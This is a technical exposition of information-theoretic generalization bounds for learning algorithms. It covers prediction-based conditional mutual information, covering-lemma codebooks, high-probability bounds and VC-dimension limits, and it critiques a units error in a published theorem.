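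Block coding thus replaces the worst case for a single data set with an average over many. Sefidgaran and colleagues describe the core of Blum and Langford's approach as the one-shot counterpart of their own, and attribute its combinatorial terms to the need to consider the worst case when analyzing a single data set. They also show what happens to these terms as the game gets larger. With ten training examples, ten test examples and four mistakes, the chance that all four fell in the test half was 4.3%, and its negative logarithm is 3.14 nats. If we pool ten such data sets, with 40 mistakes on 100 training and 100 test examples, the negative logarithm is 32.6 nats, or 3.26 per data set. As we pool more data sets, the value per data set approaches 3.28 nats. We can calculate this limit without binomial coefficients, as 20 times the entropy of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time minus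 10 times the entropy of one that lands heads 40% of the time.

The rate is at most the length of Alice's string. If |σ| bits are always enough to convey the predictions for one data set, the sender can transmit m such strings one after another, at a rate of |σ| bits, or |σ| ln 2 nats, per data set. Coding the predictions for all m data sets jointly can only reduce this rate. Like the ghost data, the m data sets exist only in the analysis, so nobody has to collect them or train m models.

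### The covering lemma

The codebook we have assumed so far can be random, like the shared list of weight settings in the PAC-Bayes example, so constructing it doesn't require knowing how the predictions are distributed. The parties draw each entry from the prior Q, using the labels they both have.

The biased coin gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose that the sequence to be described has 1,000 tosses and 100 heads, but the parties fill their codebook using a fair coin. A random entry has exactly 100 heads with probability 2⁴⁶⁴/2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 2⁻⁵³⁶. They therefore need about 2⁵³⁶ entries, which amounts to 0.536 bits per toss. For longer sequences, the cost falls toward 0.531 bits, which is the KL divergence of the biased coin from the fair one. In general, a block of m draws from Q looks like a block of m draws from P with probability of roughly

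e^(−m · KL(P‖Q))

so a codebook with slightly more than e^(m·KL(P‖Q)) entries will almost certainly contain one that does. The cost per data set is then KL(P‖Q). If Q resembles P, suitable entries are common and the codebook can be short.

An entry that "looks like" the biased coin's sequence has the right number of heads, but probably not in the right places. Finding one particular sequence among fair-coin entries would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ draws. The covering lemma, a standard result in information theory, concerns the easier search. *The Multivariate Covering Lemma and its Converse* (2015) describes the simplest case, in which someone has a random sequence and searches an independently generated codebook for an entry that is jointly typical with it. Two sequences are jointly typical if, when we line them up, each pair of symbols occurs about as often as it would under a chosen joint distribution.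 *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (2017) restates the lemma from a textbook by Abbas El Gamal and Young-Han Kim. If the codebook's rate is even slightly above the mutual information between the two kinds of symbol, the probability of finding no suitable entry approaches zero as the sequences get longer.

In our case, the sender's sequence consists of the m selectors, and the codebook entries are lists of predictions. A suitable entry has the same statistical relationship to the selectors and labels as the real predictions do. If the models misclassify 1% of their training examples and 6% of the ghost examples, the entry has nearly the same error rates. Its gap, averaged over the m data sets, is therefore almost the same as the models' gap, which we want to bound.

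This doesn't match the formal definition of an achievable rate, which requires the codebook to contain the exact predictions. An exact description can be much longer. For example, if a model answers every input by tossing a fair coin, describing its 2n answers exactly takes 2n ln 2 nats. But any other list of coin tosses is statistically just as good, so the KL divergence from a fair-coin prior is zero, and so is the generalization gap. The exact description is longer than the KL divergence by the entropy that remains in the predictions when we know both the labels and the selector. For the memorizing learner, this entropy is zero because the labels and the selector determine every prediction, so we could use exact descriptions in the table.

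The mismatch doesn't invalidate the bound on the gap, because the published proof uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality instead of building a codebook. The inequality limits how much an average can change when we replace the distribution P with Q, and the limit depends on KL(P‖Q), the same divergence that sets the size of the codebook. Sefidgaran and colleagues present the inequality as a shortcut for the covering argument. The exact definition is also conservative, because a code for the exact predictions needs at least as high a rate as a code for a statistical equivalent.

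Frequencies only make sense for a long block. A single data set leaves nothing to count, so *One-Shot Mutual Covering Lemma and Marton's Inner Bound with a Common Message* (2015) needs a different method of proof. *Empirical coordination in the finite blocklength regime* (2026) examines blocks of moderate length. It reconsiders Shannon's random codebook to find how the necessary rate depends on block length, and a conditional KL divergence again determines how likely an entry is to match.

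### The best prior and the selector

The sender and receiver may use any prior with the right symmetry, but some give shorter descriptions than others, and we can find the best one exactly. Let P_J be the distribution of the shuffled predictions given the labels and the selector J, where the randomness comes from the inputs and training. Let P̄ be the average of P_J over all 2ⁿ values of J. This is the distribution of the shuffled predictions given the labels but not J.

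Because Q is symmetric, changing the selector doesn't change the expected cost once we average over the labels. We can therefore average the cost over J as well, and the result splits into two parts:

average of KL(P_J‖Q) = average of KL(P_J‖P̄) + KL(P̄‖Q)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on Q. The second is never negative, and it is zero if Q equals P̄. The parties are allowed to choose P̄, since averaging over all possible swaps makes it symmetric. So the lowest cost is the first term alone, and this is by definition the mutual information between the selector and the predictions, given the labels:

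R = I(J; predictions | labels)

The same argument with T and type-II priors gives I(T; predictions | labels). This is at least as large as the figure for J, because the type-II priors are a subset of the type-I priors, and a minimum over fewer options can't be lower.

The identity means that R is also the average amount of information that the predictions give an observer about which positions hold training examples. The observer knows the true labels of the shuffled examples but not the inputs, because the code behind R uses only the labels. A model that treats training and ghost examples alike has a rate of zero, even if its predictions look complicated. A high rate means that a model's predictions depend on whether an example was in its training set.

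In practice nobody can write down P̄ exactly, because it depends on the unknown data distribution. Any other symmetric prior Q also gives a valid description length, which exceeds the minimum by KL(P̄‖Q), averaged over the labels.

The calculation is short for a single pair of examples with random binary labels. A predictor that always outputs 0 gives the same two predictions whichever example it trained on. They reveal nothing about J, so the rate is 0 nats. For the memorizing learner, the table shows that the predictions identify the training example unless both labels are 0. They therefore reveal ln 2 nats in three cases out of four, and

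R = ¾ · ln 2 ≈ 0.52 nats

This is the 0.75 bits we found by counting messages. The best prior assigns all of its probability to "0, 0" in the first row of the table, and splits it equally between the two possible outputs in each of the last three.

The memorizer's rate for n pairs is n times its rate for one pair, because the predictions on each pair give information only about that pair's coin toss. For 10,000 training examples, the rate is about 5,200 nats. If we shuffle with T instead, the predictions show whether each example with label 1 belongs to the training set, and they show nothing about the examples with label 0. About 10,000 of the 20,000 examples have label 1, so the rate is about 10,000 · ln 2, or 6,900 nats. The paired shuffle is less random, so the predictions can reveal less. For instance, once we know that one member of a pair is a training example, we know that the other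 is not, whatever its label.

### Why the description needs both halves

The description must cover predictions on both the training and the ghost examples. Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021) explain why neither set is enough alone in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*. Their measure, functional conditional mutual information (f-CMI), is closely related to R, but it is defined for an observer who knows the inputs as well as the labels, which can only increase the information.

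The ghost predictions alone are not enough to bound the gap. The memorizing learner outputs 0 for every input it hasn't seen, so its ghost predictions are n zeros whatever the selector, and they contain no information about J. A bound based on them would be zero, but the actual gap is 0.5. The gap comes from the difference between the learner's perfect answers on the training half and its constant answers on the ghost half, and a description of the ghost half alone doesn't capture that difference.

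Describing only the training predictions has the opposite problem. Consider a classifier that is right about every input and so has no gap. Its training predictions are the true labels of the training examples. Whenever the two labels in a supersample pair differ, an observer can use the prediction to tell which example was in the training set. With two equally common classes, this happens in half of the pairs. The training predictions therefore contain about 0.35 nats of information per pair, and the bound √(2R/n) on the gap is 0.83. With ten equally common classes, 90% of pairs have different labels and the bound rises to 1.12, which is too large to rule out any possible gap.

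If we describe both halves, the problem disappears. The perfect classifier's predictions match the labels in the supersample no matter which examples it trained on, so they contain no information about J, and R is zero.

Harutyunyan (2023), in *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*, reaches the same arrangement by a different argument. He wants to measure how much information a learned function contains without looking at its weights. He evaluates the function on a finite random sample, because most problems have far too many possible inputs to list its output on all of them. The sample has to include both training examples and new ones, because the function may behave very differently on the two.

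### Codebooks of fixed and variable size

The codebooks described so far have a fixed size of e^(mR) entries, whatever the data sets are, so R is a property of the learning algorithm and the data distribution. This suits a bound on the expected gap, which is an average over all training sets. But someone who has trained one network on one training set would prefer a bound that holds with high probability and reflects their own data.

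A fixed-size codebook can give a bound that holds with high probability, but not one that depends on the data. Sefidgaran and colleagues (2022) studied codes for hypotheses instead of predictions, and imposed the stricter condition that the probability of finding no suitable entry must fall at least as fast as δᵐ as the block grows. This gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. However, the rate must be sufficient for every joint distribution of training set and model whose KL divergence from the true one is at most ln(1/δ), which is 4.6 nats for δ = 0.01, because a block of data sets may by chance look like a sample from one of these neighbouring distributions. The resulting rate still depends only on the distribution, so someone with a single training set can't compute it.

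Sefidgaran and Zaidi (2023), in *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds via Variable-Size Compressibility*, solved this by letting the amount of searching depend on the data. The parties put the codebook entries in a fixed order. Each data set, together with the model trained on it, has its own rate, R₁ for the first, R₂ for the second, and so on. The sender searches only the first

e^(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ)

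entries. An easily described block should have a suitable entry near the beginning of the list, while a more difficult one may require a longer search. If all the rates are equal, this reduces to a codebook of fixed size.

For the memorizer with 100 training examples, 100 ghost examples and random labels, an average of 75 pairs contain at least one label 1, so a fixed-size codebook needs a rate of about 52 nats. A variable-size codebook sets the rate separately for each supersample, so a supersample with 70 such pairs needs only 48.5 nats, while one with 82 needs 56.8.

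For a fixed-size codebook, the proof only needs to apply the union bound to all the entries, much as in the proof of the Occam bound. Sefidgaran and Zaidi note that this method fails when the relevant part of the codebook depends on the data, so they use a different one.

Sefidgaran and colleagues use variable-size codebooks for their high-probability bounds on predictions. The rate for a particular training set, ghost sample and model is the KL divergence between the model's predictions on those examples and a symmetric prior, which may now depend on the inputs as well as the labels. For a deterministic model, the rate is −ln Q, the length of the codeword for its predictions. The 30,800 nats in the image example is such a rate, for one network and one supersample. It is valid as long as the parties chose the probability of 0.95 before they saw how often the network was wrong.

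## From description length to an error bound

The rate R limits the expected generalization gap:

expected gap ≤ √(2R/n)

Here R is the rate for the paired shuffle, in nats. The proof by Sefidgaran and colleagues has two steps. The first is to replace the learner's predictions with random draws from a symmetric prior, which adds a penalty of R. The second is to show that these draws can have a large gap only by chance, and to calculate how unlikely that is.

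### Changing the distribution

Let P be the joint distribution of the 2n true labels and the learner's 2n predictions. Let Q be the distribution we get if we keep the labels but draw the predictions from the prior. With the best symmetric prior, KL(P‖Q) equals R. We can ignore the inputs and the weights from here on, because the labels and predictions are enough to count the mistakes.

A small KL divergence does not by itself mean that a quantity has similar averages under P and Q, since the quantity may be enormous on outcomes that are rare under Q. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality allows for this by using an exponential average. For any bounded function f,

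E_P[f] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[e^f]

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives a short proof. Multiply each probability Q(x) by e^(f(x)), and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Call this new distribution G. Writing out the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(P‖G) = KL(P‖Q) − E_P[f] + ln E_Q[e^f]

The left-hand side is never negative, and rearranging gives the inequality.

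For example, let f equal a constant c if some event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event has probability q under Q and p under P, then

p ≤ (KL(P‖Q) + ln(1 + q(e^c − 1))) / c

Suppose q is one in a million and the divergence is 5 nats. The best choice of c is about 13.4, which limits p to at most 41%. Five nats can therefore make a very rare event fairly common, but making it certain would take 13.8 nats. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) derives the same inequality in a different way. Its method improves on the best known results for several other divergences, but not for the KL divergence, so there may be little room to tighten this step.

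To bound the gap, we take f to be λ times the difference between the ghost error and the training error, where λ is a positive number that we will choose later. The expected ghost error equals the expected population error, so the average of f under P is λ times the expected gap. This gives

λ · expected gap ≤ R + ln E_Q[e^(λ(ghost error − training error))]

The learner now appears only in R. The last term concerns predictions drawn from the prior.

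### Random signs

Because the prior is symmetric and the examples are independent, swapping the two members of a pair, along with their labels and predictions, doesn't change the probability of the outcome under Q. So we can toss a fair coin for each pair and swap its members on heads without changing the exponential average.

Now hold the labels and predictions fixed and let only the coins vary. A pair with two correct predictions, or two wrong ones, adds nothing to the difference between the error rates. A pair with exactly one mistake adds 1/n if the coin puts the mistake in the ghost half, and subtracts 1/n if it puts it in the training half. Since the coins are independent, the exponential average is a product with one factor per pair. The factor is 1 for the pairs that add nothing, and for the others it is

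(e^(λ/n) + e^(−λ/n)) / 2 ≤ e^(λ²/(2n²))

We can check this inequality by comparing the power series of the two sides term by term. With n pairs, the product is at most e^(λ²/(2n)), and dividing by λ gives

expected gap ≤ R/λ + λ/(2n)

As λ increases, R/λ shrinks and λ/(2n) grows. Their sum is smallest at λ = √(2nR), where the two terms are equal and add up to √(2R/n).

With 10,000 training examples and a rate of 50 nats, the best λ is 1,000. Each term is then 0.05, and the expected gap is at most 0.10. The bound is 0.03 at 5 nats and 0.32 at 500 nats. At 5,000 nats, or n/2, it reaches 1 and is useless. R can be higher still, because its only upper limit is the information in the selector, n ln 2, which is about 6,930 nats here. *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (2021) gives the same limit for the information the whole trained model can contain about the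 selector. The learner that memorized coin-flip labels had a rate of about 5,200 nats, so its bound is 1.02, although its actual gap is 0.5. More data lowers the bound only if R grows more slowly than n.

Sefidgaran and colleagues mention some easy refinements, such as taking the square root separately for each set of labels in the supersample and then averaging. Suppose the predictions carry 100 nats of information about the selector for half of the possible label sets, and none for the other half. The average is 50 nats, so the ordinary bound is 0.10. Averaging after the square root lowers the bound to half of √(200/10,000), or about 0.07.

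### The same proof with a codebook

In coding terms, the change of distribution amounts to choosing a codebook, and the random signs let us apply the union bound to its entries. To see this, we again use the block of m data sets and draw a codebook of e^(mR) entries from the prior.

Consider one entry. It was drawn without knowledge of the selectors, so for each of the mn pairs, a fair coin decides whether a lone mistake falls on the training example or the ghost. The probability that the entry has an average gap of g or more is at most e^(−mng²/2). By the union bound, the probability that any entry in the codebook has such a gap is at most

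e^(mR) · e^(−mng²/2) = e^(−m(ng²/2 − R))

If g is greater than √(2R/n), this goes to zero as m grows. But by the covering lemma, the codebook almost certainly contains an entry with nearly the same gap as the real predictions, so the real gap can't exceed √(2R/n) either.

In the example with 10,000 training examples, fair coin tosses produce a gap of 0.10 with probability at most e^(−50). A codebook with e^50 entries per data set is about large enough for one entry to produce that gap by chance.

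Alquier presents PAC-Bayes bounds as a similar extension of the union bound. For M predictors, the union bound adds ln M to the numerator. For an infinite set of predictors, ln M would be infinite, so PAC-Bayes bounds use a KL divergence instead.

### A sharper bound when mistakes are rare

The random-sign argument allows for a mistake in every pair, which makes the bound looser than necessary for an accurate classifier. If the classifier gets 1% of its training examples and 2% of the ghost examples wrong, at most 3% of the pairs contain a mistake, so the two error rates are much less likely to differ widely by chance.

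For the shuffle with the selector T, which picks any n of the 2n positions, Sefidgaran and colleagues prove a bound that takes the number of mistakes into account. It uses the entropy of a biased coin,

h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x)

and compares two error rates x and x′ through the function

h_D(x, x′) = 2h((x + x′)/2) − h(x) − h(x′)

This is zero if the error rates are equal and increases as they move apart. It is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two coins with biases x and x′, which is their average KL divergence from a coin whose bias is halfway between them. Let R_J and R_T be the rates for the two shuffles. The theorem states that

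n · h_D(expected population error, expected training error) ≤ R_T + ln n

The proof again starts with the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, but with f equal to n · h_D(ghost error, training error). This is enough because h_D is convex, so its value at the expected error rates is at most its expected value.

Next, we need the average of e^f for predictions drawn from the prior. Suppose these contain V mistakes in all. The prior is unchanged by any rearrangement, so every way of dividing the 2n positions into halves is equally likely. The number of mistakes in the ghost half then has the same distribution as the blue balls in Blum and Langford's bucket, and the probability of j mistakes there is

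C(n, j) · C(n, V − j) / C(2n, V)

Stirling's formula, a standard approximation for factorials, shows that this probability is roughly e^(−n·h_D(j/n, (V−j)/n)). In the average of e^f, we multiply it by e^(+n·h_D(j/n, (V−j)/n)), so the exponentials cancel and leave a moderate factor for each j. The published proof bounds the sum of these factors by n, which gives the ln n.

For instance, when we earlier pooled copies of a game with ten training examples and four test errors, the limit was 3.28 nats, which equals 10 · h_D(0.4, 0).

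The term ln n is larger than necessary for large data sets. At n = 10,000, the sum of the factors is never more than about 900, so 6.8 nats would be enough instead of 9.2. For very small data sets, ln n is slightly too small. The theorem is stated for n ≥ 10, but if n = 10 and there are ten mistakes, the two divisions that put them all in one half each contribute 4¹⁰/184,756 ≈ 5.7 to the sum, so these two alone bring it above 10. The proof leaves out the exponential factor for these divisions. The sum stays below n from about 40 examples on, so the omission makes no difference in practice.

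### Zero training error

If the learner always fits its training data perfectly, we can use the inequality h_D(x, 0) ≥ x ln 2. It holds because h_D(x, 0) is a convex function of x that starts at zero with a slope of ln 2. The theorem then becomes

expected population error ≤ (R_T + ln n) / (n ln 2)

With R_T = 50 and n = 10,000, this is 59.2/6,931, or about 0.85%. For the same rate, the square-root bound gives 10%. If the rate stays the same, the ratio between the two bounds grows with n, because the first falls as 1/n, ignoring the logarithm, and the square-root bound falls as 1/√n.

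The advantage shrinks as the training error rises. The table shows the bounds on the expected population error for n = 10,000 when both rates are 50 nats.

| Expected training error | Limit from h_D | Limit from √(2R/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85% | 10% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 11% |
| 5% | 8.9% | 15% |
| 20% | 26.5% | 30% |

When the training error is exactly zero, there is also a simple argument for the paired shuffle. Any wrong prediction must belong to a ghost example, so it reveals the coin toss for its pair, which is worth ln 2 nats. The expected number of ghost mistakes, multiplied by ln 2, therefore can't be more than R_J, and

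expected population error ≤ R_J / (n ln 2)

For 50 nats, this gives 0.72%. 50 nats are about 72 bits, so the limit is one mistake per bit, much as in the transmission game.

### Bits or nats

The paper by Sefidgaran and colleagues omits the factor ln 2. It defines h_D with base-2 logarithms, for which h_D(x, 0) ≥ x is correct, but the proof of the theorem requires natural logarithms because it uses powers of e at the step where the exponentials cancel.

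The theorem requires h_D to be in nats, like the right-hand side, as an extreme learner shows. Suppose it rains every day and no two days have the same measurements. The learner predicts "rain" for the days in its training set and "dry" for all others, so its training error is 0 and its population error is 1. Its predictions reveal T completely, so for n = 10,000, R_T is ln C(20,000, 10,000), or about 13,858 nats, and adding ln n gives 13,867. Since h_D(1, 0) is 2 ln 2 nats, the left-hand side is 13,863, and the inequality holds by about 4 nats. If h_D alone were measured in bits, h_D(1, 0) would be 2 and the left-hand side would be 20,000, which would make the theorem false.

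The statement is also correct if every term is in bits, including the rate and the logarithm of n. In the example with zero training error, 72.1 + 13.3 bits divided by 10,000 again gives 0.85%. The published formula mixes the units and would give 0.59%, which is too low. *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors* (Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski, 2025) repeats the base-2 definition.

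The paper also uses the inequality h_D(x, x′) ≥ (x − x′)², and this one is valid in nats. It turns the theorem into another square-root bound that needs no correction:

expected gap ≤ √((R_T + ln n)/n)

### Which bound is tighter

Compared with √(2R_J/n), this formula has lost a factor of 2 and gained a ln n. Sefidgaran and colleagues conclude that the theorem with h_D is the tighter one whenever the KL divergence is larger than ln n. This is true if the same divergence appears in both bounds, for instance because we use one type-II prior for both. But each bound has its own best prior, and with the smaller choice of type-II priors, R_T can be almost twice as large as R_J. With the best priors, the square-root form of the h_D theorem is tighter only if

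R_T + ln n < 2R_J

For the learner that memorized coin-flip labels, with n = 10,000, the left-hand side is about 6,940 nats and the right-hand side about 10,400, so the condition holds. The bound from T is 0.83, compared with an uninformative 1.02. Using h_D instead of the squared difference lowers it to 0.71. For the learner that predicts "dry" on every new day, the condition narrowly fails, with 13,867 nats on the left and 13,863 on the right. R_T is about 1,500 times as large as ln n in this case, so a divergence above ln n is not enough to satisfy the condition. Neither bound is informative for this learner.

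### Bounds that hold with high probability

So far, all the bounds have been on averages over training sets. For a single training set, ghost sample and model, Sefidgaran and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

ghost error − training error ≤ √( (4/(2n − 1)) · (KL + ln(√(2n)/δ)) )

where KL is the divergence between this model's predictions on the 2n examples and a type-I prior.

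The proof needs a small change because λ must be fixed in advance, but the best λ depends on the divergence, which now varies with the data. We instead apply the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to the squared difference between the error rates, multiplied by (2n − 1)/4. Because the signs are random, the average of the exponential of this quantity is below √(2n). By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ, which accounts for the δ in the formula. Steinke and Zakynthinou also bound the expected square of the gap in their analysis of what a trained model reveals about the selector.

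With n = 10,000, a divergence of 50 nats and δ = 0.01, the ghost error exceeds the training error by at most 10.9 percentage points. A bound on the population error must also allow for the chance that the ghost sample is unusually easy. If we assign δ/2 to that chance and δ/2 to the chance that the ghost bound fails, the population error exceeds the training error by at most 12.6 points.

There is a version for type-II priors as well:

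n · h_D(ghost error, training error) ≤ KL + ln(n/δ)

If the training error is zero, the ghost error is then at most (KL + ln(n/δ))/(n ln 2), or 0.92% with the same numbers.

To calculate any of these bounds, we need the model's predictions on a real ghost sample. If that sample is also labeled, there is little point in bounding the ghost error, because we can count the mistakes. For 10,000 labeled ghost examples and δ = 0.01, the ordinary test-set bound puts the population error within 1.6 percentage points of the observed rate. The high-probability versions are more useful as practical guarantees when the ghost inputs are unlabeled, like Bob's. The prior can then depend on the inputs but not on the labels.

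We also have to fix the prior beforehand. Picking the best of ten prepared priors afterwards adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

The divergence for one deterministic model includes details unrelated to the selector. Most of the 30,800 nats for the ten-class image network specify which images it gets wrong and what it predicts for them. The total is above n/2 = 25,000, so the square-root bound is useless, even though R may be far smaller.

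## How many nats a learnable class needs

The bounds so far take the rate R as given. If a learner always picks its model from a limited class of rules, we can bound R by counting the ways those rules can label the inputs, without knowing the data distribution or how the learner chooses. The count depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way.

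### Counting labelings

Suppose there are two labels, 0 and 1. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a rule for every way of labeling them, and its VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters. Threshold classifiers on the interval from 0 to 1 have d = 1, because they can give a single input either label but cannot label the smaller of two inputs 1 and the larger 0. Rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides have d = 4. Any rectangle that contains the topmost, bottommost, leftmost and rightmost of five points also contains the fifth, so no rectangle can exclude the fifth alone.

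The Sauer–Shelah lemma states that a class with VC dimension d can label 2n inputs in at most

C(2n, 0) + C(2n, 1) + … + C(2n, d) ≤ (2en/d)^d

ways, as long as 2n is at least d. The number of labelings therefore grows only as a power of n, whereas the number of conceivable labelings doubles with every new input. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the class can produce at most about e⁸⁶ of the e¹³'⁸⁶³ conceivable labelings.

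With a uniform prior over the possible labelings, describing any one of them takes at most d ln(2en/d) nats. The prior is symmetric because the possible labelings don't depend on which inputs the learner trained on. It uses the inputs, whereas a prior for R may use only the true labels, but Sefidgaran and colleagues show that averaging such a prior over the inputs gives a valid prior for R whose expected description length is no greater. So R is at most d ln(2en/d) for every learner that returns a rule from the class. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2026) restates a similar limit on f-CMI by Harutyunyan and colleagues. That limit has an additional term, (d + 1) ln 2, which matters only when n is smaller than d.

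With n = 10,000, a class with d = 10 needs at most 86 nats, which limits the expected gap to 0.13. For d = 100, the limits are 630 nats and 0.35. Above d ≈ 1,350, the limit on R exceeds n/2 and the square-root bound is useless. If a neural network can fit any labeling of all 2n inputs, counting the labelings gives 2n ln 2 ≈ 13,900 nats, even if training never produces most of them.

Thresholds produce exactly 2n + 1 = 20,001 labelings, so R is at most ln 20,001 ≈ 9.9 nats and the expected gap is at most √(2 · 9.9/10,000) ≈ 0.045.

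### Why the labels must be described together

A seemingly simpler measure, the information a single predicted label contains about its input, can be high even when the learner has found the true rule. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the interval, the true label is 1 for inputs of at least 0.5, and the learner has found this rule exactly. The predicted label is then as uncertain as a fair coin toss until the input is known, and the input determines it completely. The mutual information between input and predicted label is therefore ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, the full entropy of the label, and more training data will not reduce it.

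Sefidgaran and colleagues derive this quantity from their bound. If the prior treats the 2n predictions as independent draws from one distribution, describing each prediction takes at least as many nats as its mutual information with the input. The table compares this with describing the same threshold classifier's predictions jointly.

| Training examples n | Joint description, in nats | Limit on the gap | Separate descriptions, in nats | Limit on the gap |
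|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 | 0.33 | 139 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 0.12 | 1,386 | 1.67 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.045 | 13,863 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 0.005 | 1,386,294 | 1.67 |

The joint description is short because the labels constrain one another. Describing k labels takes ln(k + 1) nats, so the tenth label adds about 0.1 nats and the 10,000th adds 0.0001. Once we know the labels of many inputs, the label of a new input is uncertain only if the input falls in the narrow interval that contains the threshold. Under a prior that treats every prediction separately, the known labels don't help predict new ones, so each label takes 0.69 nats.

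Unequal label frequencies make little difference. If 10% of inputs have label 1, the value in the last column falls from 1.67 to 1.14. It drops below 1 only if the rarer label makes up less than about 7% of the data, and even then it doesn't shrink as n grows.

The mutual information also does not distinguish simple rules from complicated ones. Suppose a rule cuts the interval into a million equal pieces and gives label 1 to a random half of them. A single predicted label has 0.69 nats of mutual information with its input, the same as for the threshold. But the class of all such rules shatters 500,000 points, and describing 20,000 labels jointly would take nearly 13,900 nats.

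### Is the logarithm necessary?

Because the limit d ln(2en/d) grows with the logarithm of n, the error bound is weaker than it should be in the realizable case, where some rule in the class labels every example correctly. In 1994, Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth presented a learner with an expected error of at most d/n, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, that is 0.1%, while the counting argument, with 86 nats and no training errors, gives a bound of 1.2%.

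Steinke and Zakynthinou asked whether information bounds could avoid this loss. They used CMI, the information that the whole trained model reveals about the selector. They showed that for every class of VC dimension d, some empirical risk minimizer has a CMI of at most d ln n + 2 nats. An empirical risk minimizer always returns a rule from the class with the fewest training errors.

This result can't hold for every empirical risk minimizer, because many rules may tie for the fewest training errors. For example, any threshold between the largest training input with label 0 and the smallest with label 1 makes no training errors. A learner could pick a threshold whose later digits encode the entire training set, which would make its CMI almost n ln 2, the maximum. Steinke and Zakynthinou avoid this by ranking all the rules in advance and having the learner return the highest-ranked rule among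 those that tie. On a given supersample, the learner then has at most one possible output for each labeling.

They conjectured that the logarithm is unnecessary. In the realizable version, every class should have a learner that returns rules from the class, with a CMI of at most a constant times d and a training error of at most a constant times d/n. A stronger version requires zero training error.

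The stronger version has been proved for thresholds, using a learner that returns the smallest training input with label 1 as its threshold. The smallest input with label 1 in the supersample is in the training set, and is therefore the threshold, with probability 1/2. If it isn't, the second-smallest has at least an even chance of being the threshold, and so on. The entropy of the outcome is therefore less than 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, however large the supersample is. With 10,000 examples, the expected error is then at most 0.02%.

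For thresholds, a similar argument applies to the predictions of every learner without training errors, including the perverse one. Such a learner's threshold can be k or more supersample points above the true one only if the training set contains none of the first k points above the true one, which has probability at most 2^(−k). The same bound holds for thresholds below the true one. A prior centered on the true labeling, with probabilities that halve at each step away from it, therefore describes the predictions in fewer than 2.5 nats on average. The uniform prior needs 9.9 nats because it does not use the true labels, which the receiver already has.

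The conjecture is false for classes in general. *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* refutes both realizable versions, using an earlier result about proper learners, which always return a rule from the class. For certain classes, every proper learner needs on the order of (d/ε) ln(1/ε) examples to reliably reach an error of ε. If the CMI were at most some fixed function of d, and the training error at most a constant times d/n, the number of examples would only have to grow as 1/ε, which is too few for these classes when ε is small enough. The refutation doesn't cover Steinke and Zakynthinou's separate conjecture for noisy labels, which allows a larger training error.

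The same paper shows that some important proper learners avoid the logarithm. One is the support vector machine on data that a linear rule can separate perfectly. With p input features, its CMI is at most 2(p + 1) ln 2 nats. For ten features this bound is 15 nats, compared with 94 from counting the labelings of linear rules, which have VC dimension 11.

The proof uses stable sample compression, in which removing an example outside the saved set never changes the resulting rule. If we train on both members of a supersample pair together with the other n − 1 training examples, and neither member is among the k saved examples, then leaving out either one gives the same rule, so the rule carries no information about that pair's coin toss. All n + 1 examples are equally likely to be saved, so the probability that the saved set includes at least one member of the pair is at most 2k/(n + 1). Summing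 over the n pairs gives less than 2k bits, and a support vector machine needs to save at most p + 1 examples.

Other work in this period improved how bounds on information are converted into bounds on error. Sefidgaran and colleagues report that in 2021 Grünwald and colleagues used type-I priors to derive CMI bounds that hold with high probability and have a fast rate, which means they can shrink roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

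### A vote among five learners

*The optimal information complexity of VC Learning* (Hanneke and Wang, 2026) removes the logarithm for every class by letting the learner return a rule from outside the class and by measuring evaluated CMI (e-CMI) instead. E-CMI is the information that the 2n losses give about the selector to someone who has the labeled supersample. With binary labels, a loss and a true label determine the prediction, so e-CMI equals f-CMI, which is at least as large as R. An upper bound on e-CMI is therefore also an upper bound on R.

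The learner shuffles its n training examples and splits them into five equal parts. It repeats some examples within each part and drops others, so that each part looks like a set of independent draws from the full training set. It then trains a base learner on each part and takes a majority vote.

Let r(m) be a limit on the base learner's expected error with m training examples, valid for every realizable distribution. The theorem states that for n ≥ d, on every supersample that some rule in the class labels correctly,

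e-CMI ≤ 1920 · n · r(n/5) bits

and that the voting learner's expected training error is at most 5 · r(n/5). If r(m) is a constant times d/m, the e-CMI is at most a constant times d, and the training error is at most a constant times d/n. Hanneke and Wang use a base learner that is itself a majority vote of three empirical risk minimizers, so the complete learner trains fifteen of them.

The first step of the proof replaces information about the selector with a sum of entropies. Fix the supersample, and let β stand for the learner's own random choices, such as the shuffle. Then

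I(losses; J) ≤ H(losses | β) ≤ Σ H(lossᵢ | β)

where the sum runs over all 2n examples. Telling the observer β can only increase the information, because β is independent of J. Once we know both β and J, the losses are certain, so the information they give about J is simply their entropy given β. The second inequality holds because the entropy of several quantities together is at most the sum of their separate entropies.

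This sum treats the examples separately, but it avoids the problem with the mutual information between input and label. Each term fixes the example, so the only uncertainty is whether the learner gets it wrong as the selector varies. For a threshold learner, that outcome is almost certain for any input far from the true threshold.

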